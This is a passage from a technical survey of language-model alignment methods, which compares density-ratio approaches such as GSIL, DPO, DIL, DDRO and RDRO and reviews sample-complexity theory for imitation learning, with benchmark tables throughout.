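Zhang and colleagues used penalty weights of 0.2 and 0.5 but do not name the reference model, which in RLHF is usually the SFT model. Whichever model they used, the optimum is well beyond π_SFT. They kept the policy's learning rate at or below 5 × 10^(−8), at least 20 times smaller than in SFT, so training probably ended long before the policy reached that optimum.

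The experiments do not separate the effects of the three features. Every PPO run used UltraFeedback prompts, so there is no comparison with a run on the demonstration prompts alone. Changing the SFT data varied its overlap with the UltraFeedback prompts, but also changed π_SFT and therefore the reward. No reported test changes only the KL weight or only the length of training. Longer SFT failed, which rules out extra training on the demonstrations as an explanation but does not show how much the new prompts contributed.

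Li and colleagues' experiment shows that new prompts are not necessary, since Dense-Path REINFORCE reused the 100,000 SFT prompts and still beat SFT on all four models. Its KL weight was 10^(−5), a penalty so small that the true optimum would put almost all the probability on the answer with the largest log-ratio, however strange. The method must therefore depend on stopping early, but the ablations vary the checkpoint, the discount factor and the sampling temperature, not the KL weight or the number of updates.

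Sun and van der Schaar's best-of-N test comes closest to isolating the overshoot. It leaves the policy's weights unchanged, so neither new training prompts nor early stopping can explain the result. With N = 1 it returns the SFT model's own answer, and a larger N selects more strongly for a high log-ratio, much as a smaller β does. The large gains over SFT suggest that moving further in the direction SFT took improves answers, at least as judged by GPT-4. However, the classifier approximates the log-ratio, and its errors may have increased or reduced the gains.

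GSIL with β below one also overshoots, and it samples only once per round. Dense-Path REINFORCE beat GSIL by 2 to 5 points in average win rate, but Li and colleagues did not control for how far each method moved from the SFT model, so the lead could come from token rewards and fresh samples or from a larger overshoot.

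## Do the same ratio methods work on preference data?

The methods so far learn from answers that the developer assumes to be good, whereas preference data contain comparisons between answers. For a prompt x, an annotator reads two answers and marks one as preferred (y_w) and the other as rejected (y_l). In an example from Zeng and colleagues, a student asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. The preferred answer drafts an apology with a new deadline, while the rejected one tells the student to say they were busy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues note in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that such judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

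In the standard set-up, one model, π_ref, generates both answers, so the preferred answer is only the better of two samples and may still be poor.

### From Bradley–Terry to DPO

Most methods assume that annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which every answer has a hidden reward r and

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

If one answer's reward is higher than another's by log 9, or about 2.2, annotators prefer it 90% of the time. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula from an annotator who perceives each reward with random error and picks the answer that seems better. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, the result is exactly the sigmoid. Only differences in reward matter, so adding the same number to every reward for a prompt doesn't change the preference probabilities.

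RLHF fits a reward model to the comparisons and then runs reinforcement learning to maximise E_π[r] − β · KL(π‖π_ref). DPO skips both stages. It takes the known solution, proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β), and solves it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

Rafailov and colleagues substitute the policy being trained for π* and put the result into the Bradley–Terry formula:

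L_DPO(θ) = −E[log σ(β · log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β · log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))]

GSIL and DPO both replace a score with a policy. But a Bradley–Terry reward does not make Z(x) equal to one, so DPO works only on pairs of responses, where log Z(x) cancels.

SPIN uses the same loss as DPO, but the score that minimizes it is different because the pairs are built differently. In SPIN, one answer comes from the demonstrators and the other is drawn independently from the model, so the optimal score is the log ratio of the demonstrators' density to the model's. In DPO, an annotator ranks two answers drawn from the same model, and the optimal score is the annotator's reward.

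### Direct imitation learning

Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF*, argue that learning from preferences is imitation after all. The expert they have in mind is the distribution of preferred answers, written π₊ here. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Define a policy proportional to π_ref · exp(r) and fit it to the preferred answers by SFT. The loss for one example is −r(x, y_w) + log Z(x), plus a constant.
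2. Z(x) is the average of exp(r) over answers from π_ref. Estimate it from just two answers, the preferred one and the rejected one.
3. The loss becomes −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), which is the Bradley–Terry loss for a reward model.
4. The reinforcement learning stage of RLHF, at β = 1, then fits the language model to this policy by reverse KL.

The second step changes the optimum. With the exact Z(x), SFT leads to π₊. With the two-answer estimate and annotators who follow Bradley–Terry, the optimum is proportional to π_ref · exp(r), which is generally a different policy. Xiao and colleagues also derive DPO as imitation by treating the rejected answer as an independent draw from π_ref. This assumption holds for SPIN's pairs, but not for pairs in which an annotator chose which answer to reject. The derivation also gives DPO only at β = 1.

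Their own method, direct imitation learning (DIL), starts from the reverse KL between the policy and π₊. The algebra is the same as GSIL's, with π₊ in place of the demonstrators, and leads to the density ratio π₊/π_ref. Estimating this ratio requires samples from π_ref, and DIL uses the rejected answers for this purpose. With ρ(y) = π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), the default version, based on the LSIF loss, is

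L_DIL(θ) = E[−ρ(y_w) + ½ρ(y_l)²]

The paper also tests the logistic and KLIEP losses, and calls the latter "UKL". The LSIF version has no β to tune, but it weights examples very differently from DPO. Its gradient on a preferred answer is proportional to ρ, so an answer whose log-probability has risen by 5 gets 148 times the weight it had at the start. In DPO, a pair's weight shrinks as the model learns to rank it correctly.

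Xiao and colleagues say that using rejected answers in place of samples from π_ref is acceptable and works well in practice. But the loss then estimates π₊/π₋, where π₋ is the distribution of rejected answers, instead of π₊/π_ref. An answer that annotators usually prefer is rare among the rejected ones, so its estimated ratio is too large and the policy overshoots π₊. The effect is clearest in the KLIEP version, which would be SFT on the preferred answers if it used true samples from π_ref, but with this substitution also lowers the probability of the rejected answers.

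In the main experiment, Xiao and colleagues trained two chat models on UltraFeedback pairs. BBH is a set of hard reasoning tasks, MuSR tests reasoning over short stories, MATH contains competition math problems, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU.

| Model | Training | MMLU-Pro | BBH | MuSR | MATH | GSM8K | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Start | **27.58** | 41.26 | 41.93 | 2.34 | 28.13 | 58.28 |
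| | DPO | 26.73 | 43.27 | 43.65 | 1.36 | 21.76 | 61.26 |
| | DIL | 27.44 | **43.59** | **44.05** | **2.95** | **32.19** | **63.31** |
| Llama-3-8B | Start | 31.00 | 46.16 | 41.27 | 3.70 | 46.32 | 60.15 |
| | DPO | 31.58 | 47.80 | 40.48 | 4.53 | 38.67 | 64.42 |
| | DIL | **32.22** | **48.78** | **42.75** | **4.68** | **48.98** | **65.37** |

DIL beat DPO on every benchmark, by about 10 points on GSM8K and at most 2.3 points elsewhere. As in the comparison with GSIL, DPO is a weak baseline for mathematics, and DIL improved on the starting models' GSM8K scores by only 4.1 and 2.7 points. Three other preference methods beat DIL on GSM8K with Mistral, led by KTO at 36.58%. DPO's GSM8K score on Mistral matches the one in *SimPO* to two decimal places, so this baseline may come from that paper's released model instead of a new training run.

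Xiao and colleagues attribute DIL's results to avoiding the Bradley–Terry assumption and to a smaller fall in the likelihood of preferred answers. The choice of ratio loss had effects of similar size. On Llama-3-8B, switching from LSIF to the logistic loss raised MuSR from 42.75% to 47.35%, twice the gap between DIL and DPO on that benchmark.

### Direct density ratio optimization

Higuchi and Suzuki (2025), in *Direct Density Ratio Optimization*, also dispense with Bradley–Terry, but they account for the difference between π_ref and the rejected answers. Their method, DDRO, needs only single answers labelled preferred or rejected, not pairs. It assumes that π_ref wrote all of them and that the share t of preferred answers is the same for every prompt:

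π_ref = t · π₊ + (1 − t) · π₋

When annotators choose between two answers from π_ref, half of all answers are preferred, so the assumption holds exactly with t = ½. Solving it for the ratio of rejected to preferred answers gives

π₋/π₊ = (π_ref/π₊ − t)/(1 − t)

The only unknown on the right is π₊. DDRO replaces it with π_θ and adjusts θ until this modelled ratio, g_θ, matches the labelled data. Higuchi and Suzuki use the logistic loss:

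L(θ) = E₊[log(1 + g_θ)] + E₋[log(1 + 1/g_θ)]

E₊ and E₋ are averages over preferred and rejected answers. With t = ½ and the constants dropped, this is

L(θ) = −E₊[log π_θ(y|x)] − E₋[log(2π_ref(y|x) − π_θ(y|x))]

The first term is SFT on the preferred answers. In the second term, 2π_ref − π_θ is the distribution of rejected answers that the policy implies, and training also raises their likelihood under this distribution. DPO and DIL lower the probability of rejected answers, but DDRO stops lowering it once the implied distribution fits those answers.

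The formula may also explain why training was unstable. As π_θ approaches twice π_ref on a rejected answer, the second logarithm goes to minus infinity and the gradient explodes. In a 300-token answer, an average rise of only 0.23% in the token probabilities doubles the probability of the whole answer. Higuchi and Suzuki observed gradient spikes and suppressed them by passing each example's loss through log σ.

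### What does "consistent" mean here?

Higuchi and Suzuki prove that if the model can represent π₊ and the mixture assumption holds, DDRO is statistically consistent, meaning that the learned policy converges to π₊ as the amount of data grows. The proof doesn't require a particular model of how annotators choose. DPO has no such guarantee when Bradley–Terry is false, because there may be no rewards that fit the annotators' choices.

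Their example is a cycle in which annotators prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, each with the same probability, such as 70%. Under Bradley–Terry, the three reward differences would have to be equal and add up to zero, so each must be zero, and the fitted model predicts 50% for every comparison instead of 70%.

The example shows that the preference model is wrong, but not that DPO learns a worse policy. Suppose π_ref gives the three answers equal probability. Each answer then wins as often as it loses, so π₊ equals π_ref and DDRO leaves the model unchanged. DPO gives the answers equal rewards, so it also leaves the model unchanged. If the starting probabilities are unequal, the two methods can produce different policies, but a cycle has no best answer.

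Consistency is also not very distinctive, because SFT on the preferred answers converges to π₊ under the same conditions, with no preference model or mixture assumption. The rejected answers could improve the estimate when data is limited, but the experiments do not test this because the published comparisons leave out SFT on the preferred answers.

The theorem is of little use at realistic sample sizes. Its error bound shrinks with the square root of the number of examples but contains the factor 1/m², where m is the smallest probability of any preferred answer. For a 300-token answer with a probability of 10^(−29), that factor is 10^58.

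The theorem also does not cover the loss that Higuchi and Suzuki trained with. In *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*, Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026) point out that the log σ smoothing removes the guarantee. At t = ½, the smoothed loss is minimized by π_ref + 3(π₊ − π_ref), provided that this gives every answer a probability between zero and twice its probability under π_ref. For example, if the starting model gives an answer 50% of the time and that answer makes up 60% of the preferred answers, the optimal model gives it 80% of the time. The practical version of DDRO therefore overshoots the distribution of preferred answers, as GSIL does at small β.

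Higuchi and Suzuki compared this version with DPO on UltraFeedback pairs, which they split into single answers for DDRO. The table gives DDRO's score minus DPO's, in percentage points. Llama-3-70B judged the AlpacaEval answers.

| Model | BBH | GSM8K | MMLU | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | +0.67 | +0.15 | −0.27 | 0.00 | +8.24 |
| Pythia-2.8B | +0.03 | −0.30 | +0.97 | +1.35 | +8.09 |
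| Pythia-6.9B | +1.26 | −0.07 | −0.40 | +1.84 | +6.01 |
| LLaMA-7B | +0.69 | −0.07 | −1.12 | +0.25 | +4.09 |

DDRO did clearly better in conversation, but DPO scored higher on GSM8K and MMLU for three of the four models. Those two benchmarks are not very informative for the Pythia models, which scored about 25% on MMLU, no better than guessing, and at most 3% on GSM8K.

Like DDRO, KTO learns from single labelled answers, using a model of how people weigh gains against losses. On a second dataset with unpaired labels, KTO beat DDRO on AlpacaEval by about 14 to 15 points on every model. KTO's learning rate was ten times DDRO's, which may explain part of the gap.

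### A bounded ratio and a 2026 comparison

Takahashi and colleagues avoid the instability by estimating π₊/π_ref, as DIL sets out to do. Under the mixture assumption, this ratio can never exceed 1/α, where α is their symbol for the share of preferred answers. Their method, relative density ratio optimization (RDRO), minimises

L_RDRO(θ) = E₊[(1 + α) · log(1 + ρ) − log ρ] + (1 − α) · E₋[log(1 + ρ)]

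This is GSIL's logistic loss at β = 1 and γ = 0, with preferred answers as the demonstrations. GSIL would estimate the average over π_ref by sampling new answers from it, but RDRO reconstructs that average from the labelled data, giving weight α to preferred answers and 1 − α to rejected ones. The gradient on a preferred answer falls to zero when ρ reaches 1/α and then changes sign. The loss needs no smoothing, so its optimum remains π₊.

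Takahashi and colleagues tested the methods on 6,750 preference pairs from three sources. They gave KTO, DDRO and RDRO the answers as separate labelled examples, and gave the pairs to DPO and SimPO, a related method that uses no reference model. The table shows length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, averaged over three runs.

| Method | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Llama-3-3B | Llama-3-8B |
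|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 5.32 | 8.24 | **12.76** | 13.92 |
| DDRO | 5.17 | 8.46 | 12.49 | **17.27** |
| RDRO | 5.30 | 8.79 | 12.72 | 17.10 |
| DPO | **7.13** | 12.42 | 10.06 | 16.04 |
| SimPO | 6.56 | **12.61** | 9.82 | 15.86 |

DPO beat both ratio methods on the Qwen models, by nearly 4 points on the larger one, and lost to both on the Llama models by 1 to 3 points. Model family seems to matter more than size, since Qwen-3B and Llama-3B are about the same size and give opposite results. Takahashi and colleagues instead describe the pattern as an advantage on larger models. KTO's large lead over DDRO also disappeared in this comparison, where every method used the same learning rate.

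RDRO and DDRO were close on these data. RDRO did better on a dataset with only one labelled answer per prompt, reaching 17.31% on Llama-3-8B, against 15.66% for DDRO and 9.34% for KTO. Other models wrote many of the answers in both datasets, so π_ref was not truly a mixture of the preferred and rejected distributions. As a result, neither method's consistency proof strictly applies.

*BSO* (2026) extends the ratio view to safety training, which it treats as density-ratio matching. *TokenRatio* (2026) uses ratio matching to learn preferences over individual tokens from comparisons of whole answers.

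### The better of two is not the best

Imitating preferred answers has a built-in limit. If π_ref writes both answers and w(y) is the average probability that an annotator prefers y to another answer from π_ref, then

π₊(y|x) = 2 · w(y) · π_ref(y|x)

Since w(y) is at most 1, an answer can be at most twice as common among the preferred answers as in the original model. If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts and the annotator always recognises a correct solution, about 2% of the preferred answers are correct, so a model that imitated them perfectly would still fail about 98% of the time.

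A reward can do more with the same comparisons. Suppose the model gives a good answer 10% of the time and a poor one 90% of the time, and annotators prefer the good answer in 90% of comparisons between them. With unlimited data, the methods have these optima:

| Method | Probability of the good answer |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.10 |
| SFT on preferred answers, RDRO, DDRO without smoothing | 0.17 |
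| DIL, logistic | 0.31 |
| DIL, KLIEP | 0.36 |
| DIL, LSIF | 0.50 |
| DPO, β = 1 | 0.50 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | above 0.999 |

A model trained with DPO learns from the comparisons which answer is better and, at a small β, gives it almost every time. DIL also goes well beyond imitating the preferred answers. When there are only two possible answers, its LSIF loss has the same optimum as DPO at β = 1. So in this case, a method derived as imitation of preferred answers behaves like one that maximises a reward.

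The second experiment of Xiao and colleagues suggests the same conclusion. They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8b on the preferred answers and used this model as π_ref, so training it further to imitate those answers should have taught it little. GPT-4 then judged each method's summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR) and responses to Anthropic-HH dialogues. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won.

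| Method | TL;DR, against SFT | TL;DR, against preferred answers | HH, against SFT | HH, against preferred answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.22 | 57.58 | 69.32 | 59.35 |
| DIL | **75.47** | **60.25** | **73.32** | **65.02** |

DIL beat DPO by 3 to 6 points. Both methods beat the SFT model by a wide margin. Like GSIL, they also won more than half of their comparisons against the preferred answers, whereas a perfect imitator would win 50%. GPT-4's biases as a judge may explain some of this, but the result is consistent with the models having learned what made the preferred answers better and gone further in that direction.

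Rafailov and colleagues give a reason to want this. If half of all people believe a misconception, a model should know about it but should not repeat it in half of its answers.

### When the reward is wrong

Going beyond the preferred answers is safe only if the estimated reward is accurate for the answers the policy moves towards. An answer that π_ref almost never generates appears in few comparisons, so its estimated reward can be badly wrong. Training then favours answers whose estimated rewards happen to be too high. The estimated reward keeps rising while the true quality of the answers falls, which researchers call over-optimisation.

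The KL penalty is supposed to prevent this by keeping the policy near π_ref, but *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) shows that it is too weak. If rewards range from 0 to R, the optimal policy under a KL penalty can multiply an answer's probability by up to about exp(R/β), which is roughly 22,000 when R = 1 and β = 0.1.

Their remedy, χ²-preference optimisation (χPO), adds a χ² penalty, which grows with the density ratio itself instead of its logarithm. The optimal policy then satisfies

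r(x, y) = β · (ρ(y) + log ρ(y)) + a constant for the prompt

The constant cancels when two answers are compared, as in DPO, so the method changes the DPO loss mainly by replacing log ρ with ρ + log ρ. It also clips large score differences. An answer's probability can now increase by a factor of at most roughly 1 + R/β, or 11 in the example. Huang and colleagues keep the KL penalty because a χ² penalty alone can drive some probabilities to zero, where the formula for the reward no longer holds.

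They measure how well the data cover a policy by

C(π) = E_π[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]

C is 1 for π_ref and 1,000 for a policy that always gives an answer π_ref writes once in 1,000 attempts. They prove that, with a suitable β, χPO falls short of any comparison policy π′ by an amount proportional to √(C(π′)/n), where n is the number of preference pairs. DPO's shortfall depends on the worst-covered policy the model could represent, even if a well-covered policy would be good enough. Adding an SFT term to the DPO loss does not fix this for language models.

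By this measure, imitating preferred answers is very cautious. π₊ is never more than twice π_ref, so C(π₊) is at most 2 and the data always cover the target well. χPO can target policies with larger C, but it needs more comparisons to do so. Guaranteeing that it falls short of a policy with C = 1,000 by no more than a given amount takes at least 500 times as many pairs as the same guarantee for π₊.

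The guarantee assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that rewards are bounded, which are assumptions DDRO was designed to avoid. The error bound grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. The best β depends on the coverage of the target policy, which nobody knows in advance. Huang and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can achieve the same kind of guarantee for arbitrary preferences, including cyclic ones.

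## How many demonstrations does each approach need?

Good demonstrations are expensive when people have to write them, and several of the methods above are meant to work with fewer. Learning theorists have worked out how the number needed grows with the length of an answer, and what goes wrong when the model cannot represent the demonstrator. Their bounds are far too loose to predict the number for a real language model, so it has to be found by experiment.

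### Why theorists expected copying errors to compound

Ho and Ermon attributed behaviour cloning's weakness in control tasks to compounding errors. In the usual argument, a cloned policy picks a wrong action with probability ε at each of H steps while it is in situations the expert would reach. The chance of at least one mistake is at most εH. After the first mistake, the policy may reach unfamiliar situations and lose all the remaining reward, which is up to H if each step can earn 1. The expected loss can therefore be as high as εH². An error rate of 0.1% per token gives about a 10% chance of a mistake in a 100-token answer and about a 63% chance in a 1,000-token answer.

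Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, restate this in terms of the number of demonstrations, n. Let Π be the set of policies the learner can choose from, |Π| its size, and R the largest total reward. With probability 1 − δ, the error rate per step is at most about log(|Π|/δ)/n, and the learner's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most about

R · H · log(|Π|/δ)/n

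If each step can earn a reward of 1, then R = H and the number of demonstrations needed grows with H². In general, neither part of the argument can be improved.

This result motivated online methods such as DAgger, in which the expert labels the situations that the learner itself reaches. DAgger replaces R with μ, the largest loss of reward that a single wrong action can cause. When mistakes are easy to correct, μ is much smaller than R. In a mathematical solution, one wrong digit can lose all the reward, and then μ is no smaller than R.

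### What maximum likelihood guarantees

Foster and colleagues show that the H² result is too pessimistic for the log-probability loss that SFT uses. Their main assumption is realizability, meaning that Π contains the demonstrator's policy.

The idea is easiest to see when the demonstrator always gives the same answer to a prompt. The demonstrator's policy then gives every demonstration a probability of 1, so the maximum-likelihood policy must do the same. Consider a policy that departs from the demonstrator somewhere in the answer with probability p. It gives demonstrations an average probability of 1 − p, so the chance that it gives all n of them a probability of exactly 1 is at most (1 − p)^n, which is no more than e^(−pn). Adding up this chance over all the policies in Π shows that, with probability 1 − δ, the learned policy satisfies

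p ≤ log(|Π|/δ)/n

Here p is the probability of a mistake at one or more of the H positions, so the shortfall is at most R · p, with no extra factor of H. Each demonstration tests the policy at all H positions.

The bounds can still depend on length through the size of Π. If the learner fits a separate policy for each position h, chosen from a set Π_h, then log|Π| is the sum of log|Π_h| over all H positions. The table gives the resulting bounds for a demonstrator who always gives the same answer to a given prompt, leaving out constants and δ.

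| Reward | One policy for all positions | Separate policy for each position |
|---|---|---|
| Total of at most R | R · log\|Π\| / n | H · R · log(max \|Π_h\|) / n |
| Up to 1 per step | H · log\|Π\| / n | H² · log(max \|Π_h\|) / n |

A language model uses the same weights at every position, so the first column applies. If a user judges an answer as a whole, R is 1 and the bound does not depend on length.

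When demonstrators vary their answers, as most do, the bound becomes about R · √(log(|Π|/δ)/n), so halving the shortfall takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. If each step can earn a reward of 1, keeping the shortfall fixed again requires n to grow with H², and Foster and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable in the worst case. They also prove that, without further assumptions about Π, asking the expert for labels online is no better than maximum likelihood on a fixed dataset.

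They tested the prediction by cloning experts in a simulated walking task and an Atari game, rescaling the total reward so that episode length alone could not change it. As episodes got longer, the shortfall stayed the same in the walking task and fell slightly in the game. In a simplified language-generation experiment, the shortfall also depended little on length, though the results were less clear-cut.

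None of this gives a usable number for a large model. For a model with seven billion 16-bit weights, log|Π| is about 78 billion, so guaranteeing an error rate of 10% would take about 780 billion demonstrations. Pretraining evidently greatly reduces the number needed, but the bound does not measure by how much.

### When the model cannot represent the demonstrator

Realizability is a strong assumption when a model of limited size imitates people or a larger model. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that sequence length matters again without this assumption.

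Suppose demonstrators write answers of H tokens, which are all "a" 99% of the time and all "b" 1% of the time. The model is too simple to use earlier tokens, so it writes "b" with the same probability s at every position. Maximum likelihood sets s to the share of "b" tokens in the data, which is 1%. The model then writes an occasional "b" among the "a" tokens, which no demonstrator does.

| Answer length H | Answers without a stray "b", s = 1% | Answers without a stray "b", s = 0 |
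|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 100% |
| 100 | 37% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 100% |

The model with s = 0 matches the demonstrators 99% of the time at any length, but it gives the "b" answers zero probability, so maximum likelihood estimation does not select it. More demonstrations would not help, since 1% is the right estimate of s even with unlimited data.

Rohatgi and colleagues measure the error by the squared Hellinger distance between the distributions of whole answers, D²(P, Q) = Σ(√P − √Q)². They look for guarantees of the form

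D²(learned policy, demonstrator) ≤ C · D²(best policy in Π, demonstrator) + an error that vanishes as n grows

With C = 1, the learner would eventually do as well as the best available policy. They prove the following:

- Maximum likelihood has a C that grows at least in proportion to H, and C can be infinite if some policies give zero probability to what demonstrators write.
- Any loss that adds up one term per token has the same problem. Smoothing the loss and adding a cross-validation step keeps C roughly proportional to H, but the smoothing requires the demonstrator's own token probabilities, which a set of written answers does not include.
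- A method called the ρ-estimator keeps C constant at any length, so the demonstrations do contain enough information. But it has to solve a min-max problem, as GAIL does, and is impractical to compute.
- For a simple class of models with fixed features, no efficient algorithm can make C grow more slowly than every power of H, under a standard cryptographic assumption. With a vocabulary of two tokens, an efficient algorithm can divide the factor H by any chosen constant.

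Minimising reverse KL would give s = 0 in the example, because reverse KL is infinite for any policy that mixes the two letters. GSIL's behaviour depends on its loss. Its score covers a whole answer, so the result about token-by-token losses does not apply to it. Suppose the frozen copy has s = 1%, H = 100, β = 1 and γ = 0. The logistic loss is still lowest at s = 1%, because its penalty on a misclassified "b" demonstration grows with length. The Brier loss caps that penalty at one, and its minimum is at s = 0. Even with the Brier loss, the first update of a round would not move the model towards s = 0, because it matches the SFT update on average, and the SFT update is zero at s = 1%.

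### When many answers are correct

A demonstrator's exact habits may be much harder to learn than what makes an answer correct. A mathematics problem can have millions of acceptable solutions that differ in method, wording and punctuation, and a user needs only one of them. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, therefore assume that the true reward, which marks each answer as right or wrong, belongs to a small known set 𝓡, instead of assuming that the demonstrator belongs to a small set of policies. The assumption about rewards is weaker if every demonstration is correct. Any small set of policies gives an equally small set of rewards, but even two rewards can allow infinitely many correct demonstrators who choose differently among the correct answers.

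Their first example has two possible answers, 0 and 1, and two candidate rewards. Only 0 is correct under the first reward, while both answers are correct under the second. The first reward is the true one, so every demonstrated answer is 0, and both rewards fit the data no matter how many demonstrations there are. If Π contains every policy that is always correct under at least one of the rewards, a maximum-likelihood policy must copy the demonstrations on prompts it has seen, but it may answer 1 on every new prompt. A cautious learner would answer 0, which is correct under both rewards.

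That failure requires an unlucky choice among policies that fit equally well. A neural network that had seen only zeros would probably keep answering 0. In the second example, maximum likelihood fails without such a tie. Each policy picks uniformly among the answers that its reward marks as correct. Suppose a single prompt has 20 possible answers. The true reward accepts answers 1 and 11 to 20, the false one accepts answers 1 to 10, and the demonstrator always gives answer 1. The policy for the true reward gives that answer with probability 1/11, and the policy for the false reward gives it with probability 1/10, so maximum likelihood chooses the false reward's policy and is right only 10% of the time. With more possible answers, its accuracy can be arbitrarily close to zero.

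Joshi and colleagues offer a learner that avoids both failures. It keeps a weight for each candidate reward, starting at 1, and handles each prompt as follows:

1. Give the answer with the largest total weight among the rewards that accept it.
2. Look at the demonstration and remove every reward that rejects it.
3. Double the weight of every reward that accepts the demonstration but rejects the learner's own answer.

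The learner never finds out whether its own answer was right, but it makes at most log₂|𝓡| mistakes. The learner's answer had at least as much support as the demonstration, so step 2 removes at least as much weight as step 3 adds, and the total weight never rises. Each mistake doubles the weight of the true reward, so after M mistakes that weight is 2^M, which cannot exceed the starting total of |𝓡|. With a million candidate rewards, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes, while a plain majority vote among the surviving rewards can make almost half a million.

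Reaching an error rate of ε on new prompts takes a number of demonstrations proportional to (log|𝓡| + log(1/δ))/ε, regardless of how many correct answers there are. If the demonstrator is sometimes wrong, the learner aims to match the demonstrator's accuracy, and the scaling of the required number gradually rises towards 1/ε².

This algorithm can't replace SFT on a real model because it would have to store a weight for every possible reward network and search all possible answers for the best-supported one. SFT is also optimal when Π is small and contains the demonstrator. The result supports learning what makes an answer good, which is also the aim of inverse reinforcement learning, instead of copying a distribution.

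### What adversarial imitation gains from few demonstrations

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, bound the shortfall of an adversarial learner that starts from a behaviour-cloned policy. Let S be the number of situations, A the number of actions and K the number of rounds of adversarial training. Each step earns up to 1. Apart from constants and logarithms, the shortfall is at most

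(reward error)/K + H · √(S · A/n) + H² · √(S · A/(K · n))

The first and third terms shrink as the learner interacts more with its environment, but the middle term depends on the number of demonstrations, and longer training does not remove it.

The guarantee that Xu and colleagues use for the cloned policy implies a shortfall of up to about H · √(S · A · H/n) before adversarial training. To come within a fixed fraction of the maximum reward, behaviour cloning therefore needs demonstrations in proportion to H, while the number needed for adversarial imitation with enough rounds does not grow with H. Both are upper bounds, so the true saving could be smaller. The analysis also uses a separate policy for each step, the setting where Foster and colleagues found that length matters most for behaviour cloning.

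The gain comes from interaction. An agent that has drifted from the expert's path can find out which actions lead back to it, and the reward reinforces those actions. A demonstration of the correct path does not show how to return to it.

A language model doesn't have to learn how its environment works, because each token is just added to the prefix. But the model cannot delete a wrong token, so it can never return to a prefix that a demonstrator wrote. Counting situations is also useless, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about a billion two-token prefixes.

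### Can matching distributions offline beat SFT?

Since the rules of text generation are known, a learner could in principle match the demonstrators' distribution without any new data. Whether this improves on SFT depends on which rewards the adversary may use.

Suppose the adversary may use any reward that depends on the prefix and the next token. To match the demonstrations' expected reward in every case, the policy must produce each prefix as often as the demonstrations do. Because each prefix can arise in only one way, the policy must also choose each next token as often as it follows that prefix in the data. A flexible model trained to its optimum by SFT does the same. In both methods, the data provides no information about how to continue a prefix that is missing from it. With an unrestricted reward, offline distribution matching therefore gives the same result as SFT but takes more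 computation.

In control tasks, different paths can lead to the same situation, so training the policy to reach each situation as often as the demonstrator does can add information. For text, any advantage has to come from restrictions on the reward or the policy. A discriminator network restricts the reward by giving similar scores to answers with similar features, so it can score text that no demonstrator wrote. The learner of Joshi and colleagues shows how much restricting the reward could reduce the number of demonstrations needed if the set of possible rewards is small enough. They describe their learner as similar to a 2007 method by Syed and Schapire, which Xu and colleagues count as an early form of adversarial imitation.

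### Pretraining the reward as well as the policy

Developers can start adversarial training from a cloned policy, but Xu and colleagues cite several studies in which this hardly helped because the policy quickly got worse. They attribute this to the reward, which still starts out random. Their method, CoPT-AIL, runs behaviour cloning once, then uses the cloned policy π_BC as the initial policy and log π_BC as the initial reward.

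The choice of reward follows from the Q-function identities used in IQ-Learn. If the expert is optimal for a true reward r plus an entropy bonus, the expert's log-probability, log π_E, differs from r only by values V. These values cancel on average along an episode, except for the value at the start, which is the same for every policy. Any two policies therefore differ in total reward by the same amount under log π_E as under r, so the learner does not need to recover r. The same kind of reward, log π_SFT, made language models worse when Li and colleagues used it without a baseline. CoPT-AIL uses it only as a first guess, which later adversarial updates can correct.

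A better initial reward reduces the rounds of interaction needed, but not the number of demonstrations. The bound divides the reward error by the number of rounds, K, while its middle term still depends on the number of demonstrations, n. Xu and colleagues prove an improved bound under what they call mild assumptions, and in their experiments CoPT-AIL outperformed existing adversarial methods.

There is less support for their claim that the reward error is the dominant bottleneck once the policy is pretrained. This error measures how much the value gap between the expert and the starting policy changes when the initial reward replaces the true one. If the cloned policy is close to the expert, the two have similar values under any bounded reward, even a random one. By the guarantee for the cloned policy, the error term is at most about H · √(S · A · H/n)/K, which is smaller than the third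 term by a factor of about √(K · H). A random reward may still explain the early decline in practice, but the bound does not show that it is the main cause.

### T-SPIN with a quarter of the demonstrations

Experiments with language models have tested the more practical claim that self-play can match SFT with far fewer demonstrations. For T-SPIN, Wang and colleagues drew nested samples from UltraChat200k, a collection of about 200,000 conversations. They trained Zephyr-7B for two rounds of T-SPIN on 14,000, 26,000 or 50,000 conversations, and for two epochs of SFT on 50,000, 100,000 or 200,000. Both methods improved with more data. The table gives the average over all ten benchmarks and separates out IFEval where they published individual benchmark scores.

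| Training of Zephyr-7B | Demonstrations | All ten | IFEval | Other nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 38.56 | 2.76 | 42.53 |
| SFT | 50,000 | 40.65 | | |
| SFT | 200,000 | 42.01 | 19.31 | **44.53** |
| T-SPIN, two rounds | 50,000 | **42.56** | **26.98** | 44.29 |

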